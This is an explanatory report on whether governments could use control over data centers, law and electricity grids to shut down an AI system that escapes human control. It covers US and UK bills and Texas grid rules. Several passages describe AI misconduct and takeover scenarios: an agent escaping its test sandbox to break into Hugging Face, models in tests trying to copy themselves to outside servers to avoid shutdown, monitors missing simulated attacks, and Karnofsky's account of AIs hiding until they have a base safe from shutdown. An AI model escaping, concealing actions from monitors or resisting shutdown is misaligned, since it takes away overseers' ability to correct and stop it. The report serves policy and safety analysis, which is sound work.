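# Host-state control over data centers as leverage against AI systems

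## What does it mean that AI runs on national territory?

Host-state control over data centers is a government's power to regulate, enter or switch off the buildings on its territory where AI systems run. It matters most in a loss of control, when an AI system acts outside human control and the people responsible cannot readily stop it. Governments have long searched premises, disconnected electricity and seized equipment. How well those powers would work against an AI system that has escaped its developer depends on engineering, on law, and on what else governments would be willing to switch off along with the AI.

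A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Before the model can answer a question or carry out a task, a computer has to load the weights into the memory of specialised chips, which then perform an enormous number of multiplications for every word of output. The chips need steady electricity, cooling, and network links to receive requests and send results. Cruzes (2026), in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, treats energy, cooling and connectivity as limits that better software cannot remove. A site that already uses all the power its grid connection can supply cannot take on more work, however many chips its owner buys. According to figures Cruzes cites, US data centers of all kinds consumed about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity.

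Software gives governments no comparable means of control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that people can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models, while chips are physical objects. Authorities can find a large cluster because it consists of thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. They can also count the chips and deny people access to them. The paper is mainly about regulating how companies develop and use AI, and it warns that controls on computing would miss dangerous systems that can run on little hardware.

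### The layers of control

Several parties stand between a government and a running model. The developer trains the model and offers it to users. The operator runs the data center or sells cloud services from it, and a tenant is a customer whose computing runs in a data center shared with others. One company can have more than one role (Google develops models and operates data centers), but most leading developers do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Computing capacity can pass through several companies before it reaches a developer. In 2025, Epoch AI recorded an expected arrangement for a cluster at Abilene, Texas, in which Oracle would lease the cluster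 and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI.

The developer controls the model service, the software through which users and programs reach the model. It can refuse a customer, halt an agent or withdraw the model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's procedure, in which an automated monitor reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff. They must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. These controls work only on copies the developer runs, not on copies that other people run on their own chips after the weights have been stolen or published for download.

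The cloud account is one layer down. A tenant rents chips through an account, and the operator starts, stops and moves the tenant's jobs remotely with software called the control plane. The operator can suspend the account to stop everything running under it, even at several sites at once. This requires the operator to know which account to suspend, and the control plane to be working and run by honest people.

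Inside a data center, the operator's technicians, or officials with legal authority to enter, can turn off a row of machines or a whole hall by hand. From outside, the electricity utility or the grid operator can disconnect the site, which then runs on batteries and backup generators for as long as those last. Some sites also have onsite power plants that can supply them without the public grid, and there the data center's operator controls the power supply instead of the utility.

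Telecommunications carriers and the operator share control of the network links. Cutting the links isolates the machines but leaves the chips computing. This can be done locally for one building, but Michael Vermeer, in a report for the research organisation RAND, found formidable technical and logistical barriers to shutting down the whole Internet. A general shutdown would severely damage essential services, and because the Internet is so redundant and widely spread, it would probably not be fully effective against a rogue AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developer and operator did not intend and resists correction.

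The physical layers are cruder than the software ones, because an operator can suspend a single tenant, while a utility that disconnects a site takes down every tenant in it. But the physical layers don't depend on software that a capable AI might have tampered with. No layer is a master switch, since strong AI systems run across many machines and, as Axios puts it, "There's no single plug to pull." In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested a further layer of AI chips that run only with a valid licence, so that withholding the licence would stop the hardware wherever it was. This layer is still mostly a proposal. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against determined attempts to get round them.

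### Making rules and enforcing them

A data center is often subject to the rules of more than one state. The host state is the country where it stands, and the home state is the country where the company that runs the data center or the AI model has its headquarters. The host state can make rules under the territorial principle, which lets a state govern conduct that occurs on its territory or has substantial effects there. The home state can do so under the nationality principle, which lets a state govern its own citizens and companies, even abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) takes both principles from the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a standard summary of the law in this area.

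Suppose a US company runs a data center in Norway. Norway may regulate the site because it is on Norwegian territory, and the United States may regulate the company because its headquarters are in the United States. But enforcement jurisdiction, the power to carry out an order by physical or legal force, normally ends at the border, so US officers have no authority on the site without Norway's consent. The United States can still order the company, under threat of US penalties, to stop the machines, and the company's staff may be able to do so from the United States through the control plane. The home state therefore needs the company to obey, while the host state can send in police if the company refuses.

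Claiming jurisdiction over a data center is far from controlling it. Richardson and colleagues note that the host state, the home state and the country whose residents' data a site holds may all claim jurisdiction at once, and that enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements decide whose claim has any effect. They also criticise earlier studies for treating a data center's location as proof of national control. In their own sample, US companies operate nearly half of the non-US projects, measured by investment.

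The same gap between companies and territory appears across the wider AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps the positions that countries hold in the chain, from materials to finished models. Switzerland held nine positions through companies headquartered there and one through activity on its territory. Vietnam held one through its own companies and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov stress that neither link by itself gives a government control.

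### Where the computing capacity stands

A state can switch off only the AI hardware it hosts, and that hardware is very unevenly spread across countries. The most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, combines customs records with figures on domestic chip production. According to results published on 27 October 2026, 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. Customs records are useful here because almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explained in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the estimate. The US share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the same report. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but a much lower share of computing power, because it relies more on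 weaker chips, partly due to export controls.

Earlier work that counted known clusters instead of shipments found a similar distribution. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about 75% of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. Cluster counts depend on what companies and governments disclose, and Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used such data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. The Synergy Research Group's 2025 estimate, which Richardson and colleagues cite, gives the United States only 54% of worldwide computing capacity, but it appears to cover data centers in general, where the American lead is smaller than in AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but this figure counts small server halls and gigawatt campuses alike.

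For a government that wants to stop an AI system, the spread of computing power across sites matters as much as its spread across countries. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's July 2026 count of more than 60 hyperscale AI data centers, each drawing from tens of megawatts to more than a gigawatt. Three of the top 60 are in China. Together the sites have computing power equal to about 12 million H100s (an Nvidia AI chip used as a common unit), or roughly 27% of the AI computing power deployed worldwide. Nearly three-quarters is therefore outside these sites, which are the easiest to find. That puts the world total at around 44 million H100-equivalents. If 28% of it is outside the United States, the foreign share is about 12 million, as much as all the hyperscale sites combined. This arithmetic is rough because it combines two different estimates,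 but a US government that switched off every AI chip on its soil would still leave a great deal of computing power running abroad.

Governments do not always know what they host. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle figure of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. The estimate excludes capacity that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad, which Epoch AI notes is generally allowed under US export rules. A Chinese company's model may therefore run in Malaysia or the United States, where local police can reach the hardware but Chinese police cannot. Many other countries have no meaningful AI computing at all, according to a census of public cloud hardware summarised by Cruzes, which calls this group the "Compute Desert". A rogue AI could harm these countries, but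 they would have no AI data centers to shut down.

### The argument from hardware

These facts support a simple argument for reassurance. Copies of an AI model may number in the millions and do most office work better than people, but every copy runs on chips in a building that people can lawfully enter and switch off. The copies have no territory or police of their own, and they depend on power plants that people maintain. If they turned against their users, a government could stop them with much the same powers it uses to close an unsafe factory.

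Versions of the idea that people can switch off a dangerous AI are common among officials. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recalls a visit to the British Foreign Office where one of the main questions was whether people could just unplug a dangerous AI. President Trump has said of robots that "we always have something to stop them", according to Axios. Some sceptics of AI catastrophe also use this argument. An article in Neuroscience News that dismisses the prospect of an AI apocalypse emphasises that AI has no power source or infrastructure it could maintain without human intervention.

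A related but more careful argument appeared in Scientific American, from researchers who had tried to construct scenarios in which AI causes human extinction. They concluded that an AI would need to acquire the aim of causing extinction, gain control of key physical systems such as nuclear weapons, get human help while hiding its actions, and then keep running without people to support it. An AI that sought only to stay in operation could manage with much less, because the people who run the power plants would still be there and might not know they were supplying it.

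Holden Karnofsky set out the best-known contrary case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. It deliberately assumes no superhuman intelligence, only AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Karnofsky supposes that training the first such system, around 2036, takes 10^30 computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The hardware that trained the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky compares to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently. (*A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this feedback loop among the claims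 it disputes.)

Karnofsky partly accepts the objection that people could unplug hostile AIs. If the AIs' hostility became obvious, people could drastically reduce the number of AIs by shutting down the few areas where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore want a base that was safe from shutdown before they revealed their hostility. In an appendix that he calls speculative, Karnofsky suggests that human allies might hold property for them, that they might operate unnoticed inside a company's own data centers, or that a government might make a deal to protect them. In each case the AIs would still need hardware, but someone would lose the ability or the wish to turn it off.

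However, the essay's figure of several hundred million copies assumes that they run on the hardware used for the largest training run in history, which would be about the most conspicuous computing equipment possible. A population that had to stay hidden would start far smaller. Karnofsky answers that a modest amount of safe property could still house a huge number of AIs, but this depends on how many chips each copy needs.

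Other writers put more weight on timing. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI smarter than people would conceal its plans until it had code running elsewhere, perhaps in a rogue state's data center or as smaller copies on stolen computers. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman also stressed cyberattacks, because by the time an AI controls robots or territory, it has already done many things that its overseers should have caught. On this view, the outcome is largely decided before anyone considers calling the police.

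### What the argument needs

*Un-unpluggability* treats resistance to shutdown as depending on both the system and its surroundings. The same model may be easy to stop in one setting and nearly impossible in another, so the argument from hardware holds only under certain conditions.

Before a host state can act against an AI that is out of control, somebody has to notice the problem and find out where the AI is running. The evidence on detection is mixed. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of the 40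 every time. Anthropic ran these tests on its own systems, where it can read the AI's reasoning. A host state looking for a stolen copy in somebody else's data center would have less information.

Officials then need legal power to order a shutdown fast enough to matter. They also need a physical way to carry it out, either through people who can get into the site and know what to turn off or through a utility that can disconnect it. Disconnection may not be enough if the site has its own power plant.

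Enough states also have to act. The concentration of hardware helps, since the United States hosts about 72% of it. But an AI that needs only a small fraction of the world's chips needs only one host state that is unwilling or unable to shut it down, and American control over data centers in the United States doesn't extend to that state.

The last condition is that the host state must be willing to use its control. *Can we just pull the plug?* observes that AI companies have seen models in tests plan to steal their own weights and have found reasons to dismiss each incident, and that it is "hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams". A host state depends less directly on that revenue than the company does, but it collects taxes on it, and its own hospitals, banks and ministries may use the same data center.

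## Can a government legally order a data center or an AI system shut down?

Several governments could lawfully order an AI company to stop running a model, and some could order a data center to close. Most would have to rely on laws written for wars, sanctions or floods, and might learn only afterwards, in court, whether those laws covered AI. In 2026 lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed shutdown powers specifically for AI, but neither proposal had become law by early December.

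### Powers that already exist

American presidents most often turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most US sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, the president may block dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. This includes a Chinese-owned data center in Virginia and a Chinese customer's contract for rented chips. In January 2021 President Trump used the Act to order the Commerce Department to propose rules that could bar certain foreign customers from holding accounts with US cloud companies. But if an American company's model escaped inside an American company's data center, there might be no foreign owner and no foreign source of the threat, and the Act would then give the president little power over it.

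The Defense Production Act of 1950 does not require a foreign connection. It lets the president make companies prioritize defense orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities for the national defense, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. In principle, the president could order a cloud operator to give every chip at a site to government work, which would displace a dangerous model running there. That would stretch a law meant to get things produced, and its main powers lapse unless Congress renews them. Courts do not always accept an emergency as a substitute for legal authority. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress.

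Under Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, the president may close any facility for wire communication and have its equipment removed after proclaiming a state or threat of war. The president may close radio stations in a lesser emergency, such as a public disaster. Data centers communicate mainly through cables, so the wartime condition would probably apply to them, and an AI out of control in an American laboratory is not obviously a war. The section clearly covers the equipment that carries messages in and out of a data center, but a court would have to decide whether it also covers the thousands of chips connected to that equipment.

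British ministers have a much broader power under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. When an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, the monarch can make emergency regulations on ministers' advice, and a senior minister can make them alone if going through the monarch would cause serious delay. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to communications or to supplies of money, food, water or energy, so a destructive AI could easily qualify. The regulations can do nearly anything an Act of Parliament can, including confiscating property and letting ministers issue orders. Ministers could therefore close a building or tell a company to stop a model. They may act only if existing law is too slow or too weak, and the measures must be proportionate. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or within seven days of reaching Parliament if the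 two Houses do not approve them. The practical weakness is that ministers would be writing the rules during the emergency, for operators who had never prepared to obey them. The government did not use Part 2 even in the COVID-19 pandemic, when it relied on public health law and a new Act.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, and then request that its provider restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A panel of scientific experts can alert it to a risk, and it may hold talks with the company before making a request. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules also apply to American and Chinese companies that offer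 models in the EU. However, the Commission's powers apply to models as products on the EU market, so a company could probably stop selling its model in Europe and keep running it in a European data center for customers elsewhere. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so it is uncertain how much power the Commission has over an experimental model.

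Italy's Decree-Law 105 of 2019 created a "national cybersecurity perimeter" around networks and services essential to the state. If a vulnerability in networks or computer systems creates a serious and imminent risk to national security, the prime minister can order the total or partial deactivation of equipment or products in them, after a decision by a committee of ministers. The order must be indispensable and proportionate, and may last only as long as the risk requires. It can cover equipment regardless of who owns it. But the drafters had insecure equipment in vital networks in mind, and a commercial data center that rents chips to an AI developer may have no connection with those networks.

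China's Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council, the central government, approve temporary restrictions on network communications in particular regions to protect national security and public order or to deal with a major security incident. This power applies only to a region's network connections. Authorities can also suspend the business or revoke the licences of operators that break the law.

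### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the US House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, considered existing American powers a poor fit for shutting down AI systems and introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. In an announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they cited the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol had escaped from its testing sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from outside systems. They also complained that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Lieu wanted the federal government to have "clear authority and process" instead.

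The bill would give that authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market cloud prices. A covered entity is a company that operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

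The sponsors describe this as a duty on developers, but the bill's definition could also cover a cloud company that hosts another firm's model and sells access to it, if the company earned enough from the model. The definition could miss a developer that earns nothing from its most capable model because only its own staff use it, or one that launched its first product this year. If a company already qualifies through another product, whether the bill covers its in-house model depends on how a court reads the words "a covered technology of such covered entity". The Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year, and could use those updates to close such gaps.

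Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop inference (running a trained model), cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. That is a long time if an AI is spreading, though the Secretary could act sooner on information from other sources.

The Act would tell the Secretary to consider requiring a graduated response framework, with measures that match the severity and immediacy of the risk. This is weaker than the description from Lieu's office, which says the Act would "establish a graduated response framework" running from a slowdown to a full stop. A company might slow the model, give it fewer chips, disable one of its capabilities, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to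 consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Moving services may matter most in practice, because an official could much more easily order a model shut down if a hospital that relies on it could switch to an earlier version.

An emergency order requires a covered incident, and the bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
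- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The fourth kind of incident includes a system changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission. Only the second kind requires any harm, so the Secretary could act against a model that had hidden something from its monitors before it had damaged anything, which is presumably when a shutdown is most likely to work. The definition of an incident is also broad. It could cover an AI agent that ignored an instruction while working on a power company's systems, whether the agent was badly misaligned or had simply made a mistake. The main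 restraint is that the order must be proportionate.

All four kinds of covered incident exclude anything in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. Without the exclusion, a company that provoked a model into resisting shutdown in a laboratory would have to report a national emergency, and might stop running such tests. But the exclusion might also cover the incident that the sponsors cited, because GPT 5.6 Sol was in a test when it got out. One can argue that the break-in happened outside the test because Hugging Face's systems were not part of the controlled environment, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the whole episode arose from structured testing, a term the bill does not define separately. The Anthropic case doesn't fit the definition well either, because a dangerous ability is not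 by itself a covered incident. The bill could resolve the dispute over testing by stating that a test ends when a system reaches a real outside network.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary determines whether an incident has occurred. If one has, the company must carry out the order as soon as practicable. It must preserve the model weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), notify operators and users where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Officials then verify this, inspecting the site if necessary. Preserving the weights lets investigators examine the model and lets the company restart it if the alarm was false. It also keeps a working copy of a possibly dangerous model, and the bill sets no rules for guarding it.

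The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force during the review. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. This process favours speed over accuracy, which makes sense if a model stopped by mistake can be restarted but one that has escaped can't be recalled. However, the bill provides no compensation and sets no expiry date for orders.

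Ordinary violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. The larger penalty would ruin a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, earning about $1.4 million a day from its model. But a company whose model brought in more than $7.3 billion a year would take in more each day than the $20 million it paid. The Secretary can impose a penalty only after notice and a hearing, so could not fine a company during the first hours of an emergency. It would be faster for the Secretary to ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which a company would be much less likely to defy.

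The bill works entirely through the company. It does not allow federal officers to enter a data center and turn off the machines, nor does it order utilities to disconnect one. An operator that only rents out chips has no duties under the bill, even if a stolen copy of a model is running on them.

### The British proposal to close buildings

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel went further, proposing "last-resort powers" for ministers to direct the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems in them. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored his proposal, the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill is a government bill to extend Britain's cybersecurity rules to data center operators and other technology suppliers.

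NC12 would have allowed ministers to create the powers later by regulation. A minister could then have used them on reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system in a data center had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious weakening of national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale. The American bill, by contrast, would allow action over concealment alone.

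It also required preparation, which neither the Civil Contingencies Act nor any of the American emergency statutes provides for. The regulations would have to make data center operators install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown direction, keep a secure channel for receiving one, and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before reopening. Drills would establish practical details that a legal power leaves open, such as who would receive a direction at night and how long a hall full of chips takes to stop safely.

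Failure to meet these requirements would be an offence. If ministers reasonably believed that an operator had committed the offence, was committing it or was about to, they or people they designated could close the premises, turn off systems themselves, or take other necessary action. They could do this even if the operator did not respond because criminals controlled it or it had lost control of its own machines. The American bill has no equivalent power.

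But NC12's wording left out a rogue AI in hiding, such as a stolen model running in rented data center space with no customers. The amendment applied to AI systems "used or deployed" by a data center, which it defined as systems made available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. A popular chatbot that malfunctioned would have met that definition more clearly.

Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), an account of the Commons debate on 16 June, lists three amendments that MPs voted on, and NC12 was not among them. MPs rejected proposals for a strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology (255 votes to 77), a register of hostile states (258 to 151), and a limit on sharing information with foreign prosecutors (246 to 162). The bill then passed to the House of Lords.

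In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones revived the idea in an amendment listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) of 14 August. His version mostly repeats Sobel's, but it covers an emergency caused by any AI system operating from a data center, so a hidden copy of a system with no customers would count. It places duties on AI providers as well as data center operators, and sets a maximum sentence of two years in prison for failing to meet them. Clement-Jones had added a subsection on penalties without renumbering the references that followed it, so the duty to give an operator written notice and tell it of its right to go to court no longer referred to the powers to close premises.

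The bill did not clearly cover AI services. Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment in the same list to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included large language models and chatbots.

### What the British government offered instead

The government opposed a kill switch. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that after peers renewed the call for one in September, the Cabinet Office answered that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". This is a weak answer to the amendments, which would only have allowed ministers to switch off particular data centers and systems in a catastrophe. It is true of AI in general, since most of the world's AI chips are in the United States.

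Ministers had already chosen a different approach in August. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) described it as a potential ban on buying from risky vendors. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) contains the clauses, which Baroness Lloyd of Effra moved for the government. A minister could direct an organisation that provides essential services to stop using, remove or disable another company's goods or services if their use created a risk to national security. This power would cover British and foreign vendors, wherever they provided the service from. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the minister would normally consult the organisation and the vendor first. Both Houses would normally have to approve in advance which organisations could receive directions.

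In an AI emergency, a minister could use such a direction to make a water company disconnect a foreign AI model from its control systems, without cooperation from the model's developer or its home state. But the model would continue to run for everyone else, and the direction would be useless against an AI that had broken into the systems without anyone buying it.

A UK government amendment of 19 October dealt with AI more directly. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it was meant to help the government learn how AI cybersecurity incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, with the detail left to later regulations and consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and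 test their platforms. Even on Smith's reading, the amendment mainly grants a power to investigate. It could help officials recognise an emergency, but it would not let them close a data center to end one.

MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The article describes duties on data center operators and others to give notice of a serious incident within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 72, and warn affected customers. It mentions no power to shut down a data center. The 24-hour deadline, far shorter than the 15 days in the American bill, would still help a minister decide whether to invoke the Civil Contingencies Act.

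### The case against shutdown powers

Opponents of emergency powers over networks have usually worried most about abuse. In 2010 Senator Joseph Lieberman and colleagues proposed giving the president emergency authority over critical computer networks, and critics called their bill an "internet kill switch". In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access during mass protests. In their next version, the senators expressly denied giving anyone authority to shut down the internet, and Congress passed neither bill. A minister with the power to close data centers could similarly abuse it to silence a newspaper or an opposition party whose website ran in one.

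The proposals rely mainly on checks after a shutdown order. Under NC12, the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. An operator whose premises officials had closed could ask the High Court to cancel the measures and award compensation. The American bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline. Neither proposal requires a judge's approval beforehand, even for a shutdown lasting weeks. Older laws are stricter about duration. British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, and an Italian deactivation may last only as long as the risk makes strictly necessary. Legislators could add a similar limit to either proposal without delaying the first order.

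Officials could also be wrong. They would have to decide quickly, often on evidence from the company they were about to shut down, and an AI concealing something can look much like a software fault. The damage from a mistake depends heavily on whether the order covers one account or a whole shared data center. The American bill requires proportionate action and describes milder steps. NC12 would let a minister choose between closing the data center and stopping only the AI system, but its text does not require the minister to try the narrower measure first. General British public law might impose that requirement, though an explicit one would be safer.

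Such a law might deter investment in Britain, since an operator could avoid the cost of the equipment and drills, and the risk of prison, by choosing a country without one. Supporters of the American bill reply that reliable controls make AI easier to sell. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said in the sponsors' announcement. This is plausible for customers such as banks, which want assurance that a supplier can stop a faulty system. It is less persuasive for a data center operator that bears the cost of preparing for a shutdown and has no AI product to sell. The $500 million revenue threshold at least spares small companies in the United States, and the High Court's power to order compensation would reduce the risk in Britain.

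The objection most relevant to loss of control is that a shutdown law could create false confidence. No statute can guarantee that a shutdown will work, although Lieu's office cites polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a "guaranteed shutdown capability". In the same announcement, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, pointed out that models in controlled tests had tried to copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid being shut down. If a model succeeded, an order under the Kill Switch Act would not reach the copy. Britain faces a further difficulty because many of the AI systems its people use run abroad. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the argument that British firms also need to reduce their reliance on foreign technology.

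Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI backed the American bill but also called for more work on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. A legal power to shut down the known copies of a model is worth having even if it cannot reach unknown copies, because an AI that has only just begun to misbehave may still be running entirely on its developer's chips. Drills would also show officials where this power fails before they had to rely on it. However, a government with this power might approve riskier systems than it would without it.

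## Can the electricity grid be used to switch off a data center?

A utility can usually cut a large data center off from the public grid within minutes, but most data centers would keep computing on backup power or their own power plants. The laws that let grid operators cut off customers exist to prevent blackouts, so a disconnection meant to stop an AI would normally need a separate government order.

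### From the transmission line to the chips

A hyperscale data center can use as much electricity as a city, so it takes its power directly from the high-voltage transmission network. The line ends at a substation on or beside the site, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the servers can use. The substation also has circuit breakers, heavy switches that can safely interrupt the full current. They open automatically during a fault, and the utility's staff can open them from a control room or by hand at the substation. Large sites usually have at least two feeds in case one fails, and the utility has to open the breakers on every feed to cut the site off.

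The utility that owns the line normally operates these breakers. A regional grid operator balances supply and demand but generally owns no wires, so it tells utilities how much load to drop and they do the switching. ERCOT is the grid operator for most of Texas. PJM covers Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers.

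Grid operators can reduce a data center's power consumption through curtailment or load shedding. In curtailment, they instruct a large user to consume less, which works only if the people running the site obey. In load shedding, the utility disconnects customers to keep the grid stable, which doesn't require cooperation from anyone inside the data center.

### Texas

Texas has gone further than most places in writing such powers into law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, generally applies to sites that request more than 75 megawatts. It requires utilities that serve customers at transmission voltage to prepare to cut these sites off during firm load shed, the deliberate blackouts that a grid operator orders when supply cannot meet demand. The utility must install any necessary equipment before connecting a site. The duty covers only sites connected after 31 December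 2025 and exempts certain critical industrial and gas facilities. Many older Texas data centers may therefore lack the working means of disconnection that new ones will have.

The law also provides a second power for grid emergencies. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have the utility require a large site to start its backup generators or cut its load. An operator can comply by starting its generators and keep its chips running. The disclosure rule attached to this power may be more useful to a government worried about an AI. Operators must tell the utility about backup generators that can cover at least half of a site's demand, and the utility must tell ERCOT. Texas will then have a list of the large new sites that could keep running if disconnected from the grid.

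The strictest rule applies to data centers that share a grid connection with an existing power plant. In July 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a 260-megawatt AI data center, which its developers plan to build with Google beside a 265.5-megawatt wind farm. According to the law firm White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, the data center must disconnect completely from the ERCOT system within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without compensation, although ERCOT must give 60 minutes' notice when practicable. A neighboring data center at the same wind farm already had a similar duty, so ERCOT can remove a total of 525.5 megawatts of demand at this one connection.

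The companies objected that ERCOT was counting the wind farm twice. They also argued that shutting down within 30 minutes would damage servers and could destroy data. The commission replied that if only one data center disconnected, the other would use all of the wind farm's output, leaving none for the grid. It treated the risk to hardware as a commercial trade-off the companies had accepted for a faster connection. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, suggests that the order could become an early template for similar sites. However, the wider site also has 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines under construction, and a requirement to disconnect from the ERCOT system would not stop them from running.

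In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of proposed data centers and paused new grid connections in Texas while the audit ran. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the queue of connection requests had reached 474 gigawatts. The pause could delay about 300 large data centers but leaves out many other projects, according to *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026). On 18 September the commission adopted connection standards for large users that were milder than its March proposal. These measures apply to sites that want power in the future, so they would not affect an AI that is already running. *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers* (Weber, 2026) reports that the commission and ERCOT have also asked lawmakers, who next meet in January 2027, for more authority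 over data centers.

### PJM and the federal regulator

Outside Texas, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees most of the interstate transmission network, while the states regulate sales to final customers. A data center is a final customer, but it can also disturb the interstate network, so the federal and state governments both have a claim to regulate it.

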